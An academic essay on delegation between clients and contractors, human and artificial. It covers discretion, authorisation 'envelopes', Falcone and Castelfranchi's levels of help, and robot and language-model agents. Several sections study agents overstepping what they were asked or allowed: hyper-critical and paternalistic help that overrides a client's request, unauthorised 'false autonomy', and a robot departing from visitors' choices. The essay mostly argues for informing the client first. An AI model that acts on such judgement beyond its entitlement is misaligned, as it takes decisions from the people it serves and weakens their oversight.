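Unranked pairs could be common. If the three scores varied independently and never tied, one of two randomly chosen delegations would score higher on all three only a quarter of the time (a 1/8 chance for each delegation). If openness and delegated decisions always rose together, there would in effect be two scores, and one delegation would score higher on both half the time. The real share may be lower, because some requests can't be ranked even on openness alone.

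This is consistent with Falcone and Castelfranchi's view. They say that autonomy increases "along various dimensions", and in 2001 they called its adjustment multidimensional. But they also write of "levels" of autonomy, which makes it easy to picture a single scale.

Many frameworks for AI agents rank systems on a single scale. *Defining AI Agents* describes one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system can conduct a single automated task, at level 2 it can conduct a range of them, and at level 5 it can perform all tasks without oversight or control. A system that does one narrow job without oversight is hard to place on this scale, because its range of tasks fits level 1 but its lack of oversight fits level 5.

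*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also has five levels, but it separates autonomy from agency and notes that one agent may have more agency and less autonomy than another, which is roughly how Ben compares with Carla. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list monitoring separately from how prescriptive a request is, and the monitoring may be continuous, periodic or triggered by events.

A ladder is a problem because the dimensions don't always move together. A client who trusts a contractor more has reason both to specify less and to check less, but clients also use one dimension to make up for another. Anna may check Ben more closely because she has left him so much to decide. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes the opposite trade at one of its higher levels, where people specify goals and constraints beforehand instead of supervising execution. A client who moves an agent up to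 that level gives up control and may well specify more. If she does, she moves in opposite directions on two of Falcone and Castelfranchi's dimensions, so their thesis gives no basis for ranking the new arrangement above the old one.

It seems more practical to keep the scores separate. Anna can judge how many surprises to expect by how much she has left open, and how soon she would hear about a bad one by who is checking.

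### Where weak delegation fits

Weak delegation, in which the client silently counts on what the contractor will do anyway, is a harder case for the thesis. When Ben books for the whole team unprompted, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that Anna exploits a "fully autonomous action" of his. Yet she has granted him nothing. She hasn't asked for a result, left him a choice or told him she won't check. If his autonomy grew only with what she delegates to him, it would be hard to see how he could be fully autonomous here.

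Being free of the client is different from having discretion that the client grants, and this distinction resolves the puzzle. Ben is free of Anna when nothing she wants or says limits what he may do. He has discretion from her when she has given him a task and left part of it for him to decide. In weak delegation, he is completely free of her but has no discretion from her. The thesis is about discretion, so it applies only after the client has asked for something.

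*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases its definition of autonomy on a similar distinction. An agent is autonomous when there is no "operative mandate" over it, meaning that nobody retains the authority to revoke or override its goals. It doesn't matter who owns the agent or where its goals came from. If a company builds an agent, gives it goals and keeps no authority over how it pursues them, the agent is autonomous from its first step.

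By this definition, Ben doesn't become autonomous when Anna tells him to get her to Milan however he likes. She can still call off the trip or insist on a different train, so he is a delegated agent with a lot of discretion. In the team booking, there is no arrow from Anna to Ben, but there is one from the office if booking is part of his job. Falcone and Castelfranchi can also say that Ben is autonomous of Anna but not of the office, because they always specify whom a contractor is autonomous *of*.

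The comparison also shows that the three dimensions miss the difference between giving up checking and giving up the authority to revoke. Anna might leave everything about the trip to Ben and promise not to check, but still be able to ring him at any moment and call it off. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a client who transfers a goal without retaining authority has ended the delegation.

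Moving from weak delegation to an agreement can both reduce and increase Ben's autonomy, because the agreement can bind him and also allow him to do more. Castelfranchi and Falcone make the same point about organisations in *Founding Autonomy* (2004). Acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy, but it can also give the agent powers and resources and even increase its autonomy.

### Delegation envelopes

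The difference between specifying and permitting matters to clients of AI agents because they want to leave an agent free to plan without permitting every possible action. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want developers to write down what they may delegate to a system, under what graduated authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people. They say developers currently bury these decisions in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies.

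Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a formal version of such a boundary, the "delegation envelope", which is a set of actions that an agent may take without asking because somebody has authorised them in advance. They point out that institutions already work this way when they approve rules instead of each action.

An action has to pass four tests to be in the envelope. With X as the set of actions available to the agent, the definition reads:

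D = {a ∈ X : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action passes the test σ if it fits what the client wants, ε if it rests on admissible evidence, π if it uses a permitted method, and ι if the agent has the authority for it. The agent may act on its own inside the envelope and must ask at the boundary. Outside the envelope, the agent must either pass the matter to somebody with authority or do nothing.

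Armesto and Kolb's running example is an agent that must rebook an employee's flight because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it may put a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks about a fare increase close to the cap, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

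Since an agent often can't be sure that an action passes all four tests, Armesto and Kolb also define a version with probabilities. An action a belongs to this envelope if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ θ(R(a)),

where R(a) measures how serious the action is and the threshold θ never falls as R rises. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for holding a fare, which is easy to undo, and 0.99 for buying a non-refundable ticket. An agent that is 95 per cent sure that both actions pass may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

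The definition leaves the boundary rather vague. Under the formula, every action is either in the set or outside it, and a fare increase of 195 is in the set. Yet in the example, the agent asks about increases near the cap. To allow these questions, the client would have to add a margin, such as increases between 180 and 200. In the version with probabilities, she could set a second, lower threshold and have the agent ask whenever its confidence fell between the two.

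In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, the contractor decides whatever the client leaves unspecified, so the client limits the contractor's discretion by specifying more of the task. An envelope limits discretion by permission, so the client can specify almost nothing and still restrict what the contractor does. For example, Anna could ask only to be in Milan by noon and permit Ben to spend up to €130 without asking. Her request leaves 12 combinations open, but he may book only 3 of them without checking with her. He can still propose any of the other 9.

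Conversely, a closed task can lie outside the envelope. If Anna names the 8:10 and the station hotel but requires approval for any purchase, Ben has nothing to choose but still has to ask before he pays. How open a task is therefore doesn't determine how much of it lies inside the envelope.

The contrast is slightly less clean in the formula, because σ contains a specification of the task, including what counts as success. Falcone and Castelfranchi's notion of openness reappears as part of the envelope. Armesto and Kolb mainly add ε and ι, which concern grounds and authority.

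The two approaches differ most over options the client has never thought of. If Anna specifies only the result, Ben may choose the overnight coach, because she didn't exclude it. If his envelope permits "any of the four morning trains", he has to ask before choosing the coach, but if it permits "any transport under €60", he doesn't. An envelope protects the client from surprises only if she lists what the agent may do. If she lists only what it may not do, she has to foresee them, as she would when specifying a task.

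Armesto and Kolb prove that tightening the tests can only shrink the envelope. If each new test implies the old one, any action that passes the new tests also passes the old ones, so the new envelope lies inside the old one. When Anna lowers Ben's limit from €150 to €130 and then to €120, his envelope shrinks from 6 combinations to 3 to 1. The result doesn't cover changes that give the agent new tools or actions. It also doesn't rank every pair of envelopes, for the same reason that some pairs of requests can't be ranked by openness.

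Being permitted to take each step does not mean being permitted to take them all together. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a person may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. If Ben may spend up to €60 on a train and up to €130 on a hotel, every train and hotel in the table is within its limit, but a further limit of €150 on the whole trip permits only 6 of the 12 combinations. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on sequences of actions, which can cover accumulated risk and the order of the steps.

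They also suggest measuring how much an envelope changes when somebody rewords the permission slightly. For a single rewording, stability is 1 minus the fraction of all actions in the two envelopes that appear in only one of them. If "at most €130" becomes "under €130", Ben loses the 6:10 with the station hotel and keeps the other two combinations, so the stability is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. This would be a useful warning for a client who thinks that both phrases mean the same thing.

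With an envelope, Anna no longer needs to approve every booking, but somebody has to judge whether each one falls within it. The office card can enforce a spending limit by declining a payment of €131. Somebody has to interpret a limit such as "a reasonable hotel near the meeting", and if that is Ben, he is deciding how far his own permission extends. If he wrongly thinks a booking is within the limit, he won't ask Anna about it, because he won't realise he needs to.

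Armesto and Kolb propose measuring such cases with a "false-autonomy rate", the share of unauthorised actions that an agent takes without referring them to anyone. They would also count needless referrals, since an agent that always asks is safe but unusable. They predict that an agent's success in institutions depends more on the size and stability of its envelope, and on its compliance, than on its accuracy, but they have not yet tested the framework.

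## Doing more, less or other than was asked

Ben can also make decisions that Anna hasn't left to him. Suppose she tells him to book the 8:10, and he books the 7:10 because he has read that engineering works will delay the 8:10 past noon. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi describe autonomy as the possibility of unexpected behaviour that departs from a request, including a refusal. By that description, Ben has some autonomy however much detail Anna specifies, because he can always disregard some of it.

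### The levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi compare the task the contractor adopts with the task the client delegated. In literal help, the contractor adopts exactly what the client delegated. In overhelp, it does more but leaves the client's plan as it is. In critical help, it achieves the relevant results of the requested action but changes the action or the plan. Critical overhelp combines a changed plan with extra results. In hyper-critical help, the contractor adopts one of the client's goals or interests that the client did not take into account, and so neither performs the requested action nor fully achieves its results.

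The symposium paper mentions sub-help without defining it. Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, define it as achieving only part of the result the client delegated. They also list critical sub-help, in which the contractor achieves part of the result and changes the plan.

Suppose Anna asks Ben to book her a seat on Tuesday's 8:10 train and a room at the station hotel for that night. She wants to reach Milan by noon and have somewhere to sleep.

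| Level of help | How much of the result Anna gets | Her plan | What Ben does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Part of it | Ben keeps it | He books the train and leaves the room to her |
| Literal help | All of it | Ben keeps it | He books the 8:10 and the station hotel |
| Overhelp | All of it and more | Ben keeps it | He books both, and a taxi to her meeting |
| Critical help | All of it | Ben changes it | He books the 7:10, because of the engineering works, and the station hotel |
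| Critical overhelp | All of it and more | Ben changes it | He books the 7:10, the station hotel and a taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | None of it, or not all | Ben drops it | He books neither and gets her an appointment at the passport office on Tuesday, because her passport has expired and she flies to Tokyo on Friday |

"Sub-help" has been used for both a choice and a failure. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a good collaborator does less than the client expected if it lacks the competence or knowledge for the rest. Ben might leave the hotel to Anna because he knows he can't judge noise. But *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study of a museum robot, uses the term for cases where the robot attempts literal help, fails, and still achieves a sub-goal. It would be better to distinguish the two. If Ben takes on both bookings and the hotel's website crashes, he has adopted the whole task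 and achieved half of it. Anna needs to know whether he chose to leave the hotel to her or tried to book it and failed, because if he tried and failed, he is still trying to get her a room.

The level of help also depends on how much the client specified. With four trains and three hotels to choose from, Ben can arrange Anna's trip to Milan in 12 ways. If she names the 8:10 and the station hotel, only one of these is literal help and the other 11 are critical help. If she asks only to be there by noon and have a room, all 12 are literal help. Booking the 7:10 and the guest house would therefore override the first request but satisfy the second.

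### What the contractor has to know

Falcone and Castelfranchi give several reasons why doing as the client asked might not serve her. The action may be impossible, as when the 8:10 is full, or pointless, as when the supplier has moved the meeting to Rome. It may endanger another of her goals, such as the trip to Tokyo, or there may be a better way to get what she wants. They trace these problems to the client's limited knowledge of the domain and of the agents who help her.

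Ben can discover that the train is full just by trying to book it, but he can't discover that the trip is pointless unless he knows what it is for. Literal help requires him to understand only the task. Overhelp requires him to know what comes next in Anna's plan, or he won't think of the taxi. Hyper-critical help requires him to know her goals outside the plan and how much they matter to her compared with the plan's goal.

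Critical help is harder than it looks because Ben has to know which results are relevant. Suppose Anna chose the 8:10 because Carla will be on it and they plan to rehearse their presentation. The 7:10 gets Anna to Milan by noon, but she misses the rehearsal. Ben thinks he has given critical help, but he has given critical sub-help, and he couldn't have known this from the words "the 8:10".

Cantucci and Falcone, in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), accordingly require a helpful robot to understand its user's higher goals, expectations and interests. These include what they call active goals, which the user could reasonably have decided to pursue and which the robot can foresee. Such goals give the robot more information than the request alone, but the robot is guessing when it attributes them to the user. Anna may not want the cheapest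 train, even though it would be reasonable for her to want it.

Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that such a helper, like a contractor with an open task, obeys less predictably. Whether this is worth it depends on the client as well as the contractor. Let p be the share of Anna's requests that are sound as they stand, d the share of faulty requests that Ben puts right, and f the share of sound requests that he wrongly changes. If all mistakes are equally costly, his critical help does more good than harm when

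(1 − p)d > pf.

Suppose Ben corrects 80 per cent of faulty requests (d = 0.8) and spoils 5 per cent of sound ones (f = 0.05). If 900 of Anna's 1,000 requests are sound, he corrects 80 faulty ones and spoils 45 sound ones. Anna gains overall, though 125 times she gets something she didn't ask for. A more careful client might make 980 sound requests out of 1,000. Ben would then correct 16 and spoil 49, and this client would do better with an assistant who just obeyed. The break-even point is about 94 per cent sound requests.

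A contractor can avoid much of this harm by asking first. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that it may either propose a different plan or carry one out directly, but their levels of help don't distinguish between the two. If Ben proposes each change and waits for an answer, Anna can reject the 45 bad ones, but he has to interrupt her 125 times. Proposals work less well when she is in meetings all day and the 7:10 has two seats left, because the seats may be gone before she replies.

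### Help that nobody requested

Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe agents that help without being asked, for example by offering their services or by anticipating what the client would want and doing it. If Ben reserves a seat before Anna has thought about the trip, his help has no level, because the levels compare what he takes on with what she delegated.

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read short scenarios where an AI waited to be asked for help, offered help unasked, or provided it unasked. Participants found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening to themselves than requested help. They found the offer as threatening as the help itself, even though an offer leaves the decision to the person who receives it. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected less of it.

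The type of help accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how threatened people felt, and they were imagining an encounter, not dealing with an assistant they knew. Anna's case also differs because she has already asked Ben to handle the booking, so a suggestion about the 7:10 hardly implies that she can't manage her own travel. Still, the result suggests that a contractor who asks first can offend, so asking protects Anna's plan better than her feelings.

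### Conflicts with a well-meaning contractor

When Ben books the 7:10, he does something other than what Anna wants, which already looks like a conflict. Falcone and Castelfranchi think such a conflict usually ends quickly, because he means to help and she expects some initiative from him. They are interested in the cases where it doesn't. They leave out misunderstandings of the request, and *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* also leaves out conflicts over the helper's personal interest and over who monitors the work. In the remaining conflicts, Ben has understood Anna and wants what is good for her, but she still objects.

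Anna may object because Ben's initiative causes trouble for her goals. A plan often involves several people, and Ben may know only his part. If he moves Anna to the 7:10 while a colleague is bringing her display stand to the 8:10, the change interferes with the rest of the plan. If he orders a taxi when the supplier is already sending a car, the taxi is unnecessary. Overhelp can cause this second problem even though it leaves the client's plan intact, because the contractor may unknowingly duplicate something already arranged.

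Anna may also think that Ben's action won't have the result he expects. Ben believes that the 7:10 avoids the engineering works, but Anna has heard that they start at six. Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that the client *believes* the action will fail, so this conflict can arise even if Ben is right. Better evidence about the works can resolve it, but wouldn't help the colleague with the display stand, who needs Ben to tell him about the change.

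A third objection concerns the contractor's role. Anna may accept that the 7:10 is the better train and still say that changing trains wasn't Ben's decision to make. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a contractor may exceed what the client thinks its job or rank permits, especially in organisations, and that this applies to sub-help as well as to overhelp and critical help. A trainee can overstep as much by leaving out part of a task because he thinks it unnecessary as by adding to the task.

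One could try to reduce this objection to the others by saying that Anna also has the goal of deciding about her own travel, and that Ben has frustrated it. That seems correct, but this goal is special because no train Ben could have picked would have satisfied it. People seem to judge the result and the manner separately. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (2024), found that visitors liked a tour better when a robot departed from their request but were less satisfied with the robot's choice. Falcone and Castelfranchi don't pursue conflicts of role, which they say go beyond their analysis of plans.

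Cantucci and Falcone's 2023 paper describes similar conflicts from the user's side. The user may not understand why the robot is doing something else, doubt that it is acting for her benefit, find its behaviour unacceptable, or deny that it is entitled to make such proposals. Doubt can arise even when the helper means well, because a client can't see its intentions. If the 7:10 is €15 cheaper than the 8:10, Anna may suspect Ben moved her to please the finance department. Cantucci and Falcone want the helper to explain its reasons, which should at least deal with misunderstanding and doubt. An explanation is less likely to satisfy someone who thinks the decision wasn't the helper's to make.

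### Entitlement

Whether Ben oversteps depends on whether he is entitled to do what he does, meaning that he and Anna share the knowledge that she is committed not to oppose it or be surprised by it. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that clients normally also entitle contractors, explicitly or implicitly, to give deeper help.

The definition doesn't quite support this. Under it, Anna entitles Ben to do τ by delegating τ to him. Critical help means pursuing a different task, τ′, and asking for τ doesn't commit her to anything about τ′. Something else has to extend the entitlement. She may have told him to switch trains if there is a problem, or she may have thanked him each of the three times he switched her train before. Or everyone in the office may know that whoever books travel also deals with delays.

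Entitlement requires common knowledge, so Ben isn't entitled to make a change just because Anna wouldn't mind. If he doesn't know she wouldn't mind, he has to ring her or take a chance. If he wrongly believes she wouldn't mind and makes the change, he acts in good faith but without entitlement. He can also be entitled to some changes and not others. If Anna has sent him three messages thanking him for booking trains an hour earlier, he has still learned very little about whether he may put her on an overnight coach.

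Entitlement protects Ben only from the complaint that he had no right to make a change. If he misreads the notice about the works and moves Anna to a slower train, she can still complain that he was careless. Her consent also doesn't bind anyone else. She can let him replace the hotel she named, but if the office has to approve every hotel, she can't entitle him to skip that step.

### Serving an interest the client overlooked

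Hyper-critical help is the hardest level to defend, because Anna asked for a train and a room and gets neither, but the passport case shows why somebody might want it. Ben opens her file to book the train and sees that her passport has expired. The only appointment that would get her a new one before Friday is at eleven on Tuesday. Few people would think it more helpful for him to book the 8:10 train as she asked, say nothing about the passport and let her miss her trip to Tokyo.

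Even young children seem to understand that helping someone can mean not doing what they ask. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) cites an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which another child asked for chocolate, which they preferred to fruit snacks, but would be sick after eating it. Most children offered the fruit snacks instead. The paper connects such help with Adam Smith's view that true empathy is more than mirroring another person's feelings, and it attributes the mirroring view to David Hume. In its example, someone waits backstage at a talent show with a friend who is excited to perform but can't sing. A helper who only mirrored the friend's feelings would be excited too, while one who understands what is about to happen wants to talk him out of it.

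But that helper only tries to persuade the singer, who can still go on stage. The museum examples in *Redefining User Expectations* are mostly similar. A visitor asks a robot to take her to see a Picasso. If the robot detects low blood sugar, it recommends a stop at the bar. It calls a doctor or an ambulance itself only if it detects an abnormal heart rate. Hyper-critical help is much easier to defend as a suggestion, or in an emergency, than as something Ben does on an ordinary Friday while Anna is at her desk.

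The level also fits awkwardly with the definition of adoption, which says that Ben adopts a goal because it is Anna's and only for as long as it is hers. The passport case just about fits. Anna wants to go to Tokyo, a new passport is a means to that, and Ben would drop the appointment if she cancelled the trip. But suppose Ben thinks she is exhausted and, to let her rest, leaves the train unbooked and tells the supplier that she will join by video. Rest may be in her interest, but it isn't one of her goals, so Ben isn't adopting a goal of hers.

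Notes on a lecture by Castelfranchi, *For a Science-oriented AI & not servant of the business*, distinguish a person's interests from her goals. Her interests are what is better for her and her goals, whether or not she understands or pursues them. Someone who looks after another person's interests, even against that person's current goals, has a "tutelary role", as parents and teachers do. Adoption would cover Ben's concern for Anna's rest only if it included having a goal because it is in another agent's interest.

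This extension removes a safeguard, because Anna can end Ben's efforts towards a goal of hers by giving it up, but she can't end her interest in rest by saying that she isn't tired. If Ben acts on her interest as he sees it, he may take her protest as further evidence that she needs a holiday. Castelfranchi asks who judges what is better for a person, and whether an agent that decides "for us" does so for our good or merely in our place.

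Philosophers disagree about whether Ben would be helping Anna at all. Bottazzi and Troquard (2014), in *Help as a form of control*, contrast their view with Raimo Tuomela's. Tuomela holds that help must contribute to the other person's goal and that the person must accept it, so the passport appointment isn't help unless Anna accepts it. Bottazzi and Troquard hold that someone can help a person who is unaware of it or unwilling, but that the help is triggered by that person trying to do something. Anna is arguably trying to get to Tokyo, so the appointment could count as help. She isn't trying to rest, so the video call isn't help on either view.

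An action can count as help without being justified. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) offers a more useful test, whether the action expands or improves the set of life plans open to a person or shrinks it to suit somebody else's goals. The paper calls the first assistance and counts unjustified paternalism as one form of the second. Ben keeps Tokyo open by taking the appointment, but he may close off Milan by leaving the train unbooked, and he gains nothing by that if the ticket is refundable. He could instead take the appointment, book the train and tell Anna that the two clash and she has to choose. This would keep both options open for her, and it would be overhelp by Falcone and Castelfranchi's definitions.

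So the argument for hyper-critical help mostly supports telling Anna about her passport. Ben needs to go further only if he can't reach her, can't keep both options open and has good reason to think she would choose Tokyo. This could happen if she doesn't answer her phone and the ticket is non-refundable. He should then take whichever step she can most easily undo, and tell her as soon as he can.

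Repeated rescues may also cause a problem that isn't visible in any single rescue. *External assistance to autonomy a fundamental conundrum in human affairs* (2025) argues that the more directly effective outside help is, the more it overrides or undercuts self-help. The paper discusses education, where this is a serious worry because pupils are supposed to learn to manage alone. It is less serious in delegation, since Anna doesn't need to become good at booking trains. But if Ben always catches her expired documents, she may stop checking them, even though nobody has agreed that this is now his job.

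### Whether an open request allows it

When Anna gives Ben an open task, such as getting her to Milan by noon, she lets him choose the means but not the end. Hyper-critical help replaces the end with one he judges better. If Ben sends her to a passport office at eleven instead, he can't satisfy her request. Making the request more open turns much critical help into literal help, as with the 12 combinations of train and hotel, but the passport appointment would still be hyper-critical help.

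A conditional request can permit part of this. If Anna says, "Book me on the 8:10 if you think I should go," and Ben decides that she shouldn't, he does exactly what she asked by leaving the train unbooked. He still has no instruction to make the appointment. For that, Anna would have to delegate a wider task, such as looking after all her travel for the week. Both trips would then be part of the task, and sorting out the passport would be literal help.

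Openness is some evidence of entitlement, since a client who leaves a lot to a contractor presumably trusts its judgement. But on Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, trust is always trust for a particular goal. Anna may leave every detail of the journey to Ben because he knows the timetable by heart, and that gives him no reason to think she wants his opinion on whether she is too tired to travel.

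## Robots and software agents that use these distinctions

Ben needs no theory of delegation to guess that Anna would want to hear about her expired passport, but a robot's designer has to specify when the robot may accept a task, how much of the plan it may fill in and when it may depart from a request. A Swedish group has used Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinctions to coordinate uncrewed aircraft. Castelfranchi and Falcone have also worked with Filippo Cantucci on robots that choose how closely to follow a request.

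### Aircraft that delegate to each other

*A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, by Doherty, Heintz and Landén, describes software for teams of aircraft and human operators on emergency missions, such as searching for people lost in the wilderness. Operators and aircraft can delegate tasks to each other, and aircraft can also delegate to other aircraft.

Doherty and colleagues found Castelfranchi and Falcone's account illuminating but too informal to program. They therefore turned strict delegation into a speech act, S-Delegate(A, B, τ), with exact conditions before and after it. They also added a third element to the task, which becomes τ = (α, φ, cons). Here φ is the result that Castelfranchi and Falcone write as g, and cons is a set of constraints such as deadlines and fuel limits. Client A can delegate τ to contractor B only if:

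- A has the goal φ.
- A believes that B can do τ.
- A believes that it depends on B for τ.
- B believes that it can do τ.

Afterwards, B has the goal φ, is committed to the task and believes that A also has the goal. A intends B to perform α. A and B mutually believe all of this, and that B is socially committed to A.

This is close to Falcone and Castelfranchi's list of ten mutual beliefs, but it leaves out the client's goal of not doing the task itself. The omission makes sense for these aircraft because, as Doherty and colleagues describe the process, an aircraft looks for a contractor only after finding that it can't reach the goal alone. Unlike Anna, who could book her own ticket but would rather not, the aircraft doesn't need to decide against doing the task itself.

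The conditions after the speech act also include that B can do τ, although beforehand B only has to believe that it can. Asking Ben to book a ticket doesn't make him able to book one. This matters less in the working system, because an aircraft checks its abilities and resources before it accepts. For a basic action such as flying somewhere, it needs the right equipment, enough fuel or battery power, and constraints that it can satisfy together.

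Suppose a helicopter is 6 kilometres from its destination and can fly at 5 to 15 metres per second, so the flight takes between 400 and 1,200 seconds. If the operator allows ten minutes, the helicopter can still choose any speed from 10 to 15 metres per second. With a five-minute deadline, it can't do the task. A deadline therefore limits the contractor's discretion without specifying which option to take, much as Anna's budget limited Ben's.

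Doherty and colleagues represent a partly specified task as a "task specification tree". One of their examples is a mission to scan two areas at the same time and then fly to a third place. The top of the tree puts the scanning before the flight, a branch puts the two scans in parallel, and the ends of the branches are the scans and the flight. Each part has slots for the aircraft that will do it and for its start and end times, which the operator can fill or leave open.

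A tree can also contain a goal node, which specifies only a result. Before an aircraft can execute it, a planner has to replace the node with a branch of actions that would bring the result about. A tree of basic actions with every slot filled is closed delegation, while a single goal node with few constraints is very open delegation. Another type of node has the aircraft make a choice during the mission by testing a condition, which resembles Castelfranchi and Falcone's "If q, do τ".

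For each part of the tree, the system then finds the aircraft with the right equipment and holds an auction, in which each bids the extra cost of taking on the work. It tries the lowest bidder first. In the scanning example, one aircraft accepts the whole mission, delegates one scan and the final flight to a second aircraft, and delegates the other scan to a third. After each step, the system checks whether it can still satisfy all the constraints together. If it can't, it goes back and tries another aircraft. Once the tree contains no unplanned goals, this search will eventually find a workable allocation if there is one.

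Before takeoff, the client approves the plan or asks for the next one. The contractors may adjust some details during the flight within the agreed constraints. If a constraint fails and they can't repair the plan locally, the search starts again. A client who delegates only a result therefore still has to approve the method, so open delegation gives the contractors less freedom here than Ben has when Anna lets him book whatever he likes.

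Doherty and colleagues built a prototype, tested it in simulation and on aircraft, and applied it to an emergency-services scenario. Their work shows that engineers can turn strict, open and closed delegation into running software. It is much weaker evidence that more open delegation gives a contractor more discretion, because they designed the planner to fill in more when the operator leaves out the plan.

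### Robots that choose a level of help

An aircraft in this system fills in the details its client left unspecified. Cantucci and his colleagues want a robot that can also change something the client did specify, when it has reason to think this would serve the client better.

The robot in *Redefining User Expectations* first builds a profile of the user from what the user tells it and from non-verbal cues. It then attributes beliefs and goals to the user, including goals the user hasn't mentioned. In an "internal negotiation", it weighs the request against these goals and against circumstances such as how crowded a room is, then chooses a level of help, from literal help upwards. It can also explain its choice. Cantucci and Falcone (2023) argue that people need to see a robot's behaviour in mental terms to trust it, so an explanation like "I thought you would rather avoid the crowd" should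 work better than an account of the calculation behind the choice.

Everything after the first step depends on how well the robot understands the user. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021), in *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, therefore add "self-trust", the robot's estimate of its own ability to perceive users and predict what they want. They designed a simulated experiment in which this ability gradually gets worse, aiming to show that a robot that learns its own level of self-trust can still keep its users satisfied. In their 2022 article, Cantucci and colleagues describe the simulation as the first in a series of tests of the architecture.

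An invented example shows why self-trust could help. Suppose users rate a literal tour of a museum at 3 out of 5. They rate a tour based on the robot's guess about their wishes at 5 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the robot guesses right 80 per cent of the time, guessing averages 4.2, so it should guess. If its camera deteriorates and it is right only 30 per cent of the time, guessing averages 2.2, so it should go back to literal tours. A robot that still relied on its old success rate would keep guessing.

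A simulation can test whether such a mechanism copes with failing perception. Finding out what people make of a robot's initiative requires real visitors.

### The museum experiment

In their 2024 paper, Cantucci and colleagues report an experiment with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition centre in Rome. A small humanoid robot called Nao asked each visitor which artistic periods they liked most and least, how much detail they wanted and how many other people they could tolerate in a room. It then guided them through two on-screen virtual tours drawn from a collection of 344 artworks.

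One tour gave literal help by showing the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. The other gave critical help, so it could include important works from other periods and took account of how crowded the imaginary rooms were. To imitate a crowd, the researchers disturbed the picture of an artwork and played background noise over the robot's description. Each visitor saw both tours in random order and answered the same questions after each.

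| Average rating | Scale | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the quality of the tour | 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice | 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise at the robot's choices | −5 to 5 | 3.25 | 3.49 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Critical help raised satisfaction with the tour by about a third of a standard deviation and lowered satisfaction with the robot's choice by about as much. The researchers had expected both to rise. They suggest that help that goes beyond the request can cause misunderstanding and doubt, even when people like the result.

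The gain in satisfaction with the tour is less certain than the averages suggest, because it was significant only among visitors who saw the critical tour before the literal one. The paper's discussion says that the finding didn't depend on the order, which conflicts with its own analysis.

It is also unclear what the visitors liked about the critical tour. The robot chose works partly to avoid crowds, so visitors may have had a better view and less noise. They might have been just as pleased with a literal tour of quiet rooms. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a third tour that kept to the favourite period but avoided the crowds.

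The lower rating for the robot's choice is also hard to interpret, because visitors rated their satisfaction with the choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had expressed at the start. A visitor who had asked for the Renaissance and received some Baroque paintings might give a low score simply because the robot hadn't followed the request, without minding that it used its judgement. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people separate the outcome of help from how it is given.

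This experiment doesn't show whether explanations make critical help more acceptable, because the robot gave its explanation after the interaction, too late to affect the ratings. The researchers left the explanation's effect to a later study.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a more open request gives the contractor more discretion. Visitors made the same kind of request in both conditions, and the order of the two kinds of help was random. The ratings measure what people think of a robot that uses discretion. To test the effect of the request, researchers could ask for particular paintings, for any paintings from one period, or just for a good tour, and count how many different tours each request produced. The contractors would have to be people, or programs not based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. Otherwise the result would be built into their design, as it is with the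 aircraft.

### Agents based on language models

Language models now plan and carry out tasks as software agents, and they often delegate to other agents. One reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, but it can give parts of a large job to other copies of itself and get back only short results. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which is about training models to do this well, cites Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 article on what good delegation requires. The client has to judge when to delegate, what each part should cover, what background to give and how to combine the results. Giving too little background can cause the same kind of trouble as when Ben planned a six-minute change of trains without knowing about Anna's display stand.

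*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a study in which users could either perform an operation themselves or give it to an agent, so the researchers could record actual delegation instead of asking about it. The paper cites earlier work which found that trust correlated more strongly with people's preferences for delegating to AI than motivation, difficulty or risk did. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that trust drives delegation, although stating a preference is different from deciding to rely on an agent.

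Tomašev and colleagues cite the 1998 article for the point that delegation involves more than dividing up a job, but their framework for AI delegation uses its own categories, which don't include weak delegation or levels of help. They define delegation as including a transfer of authority and responsibility, so silent reliance wouldn't count. Their distinction between "atomic execution" and "open-ended delegation" comes closest to the 1998 article, resembling its distinction between closed and open delegation. In atomic execution, an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, while in open-ended delegation it has the authority to divide up an objective and pursue sub-goals.

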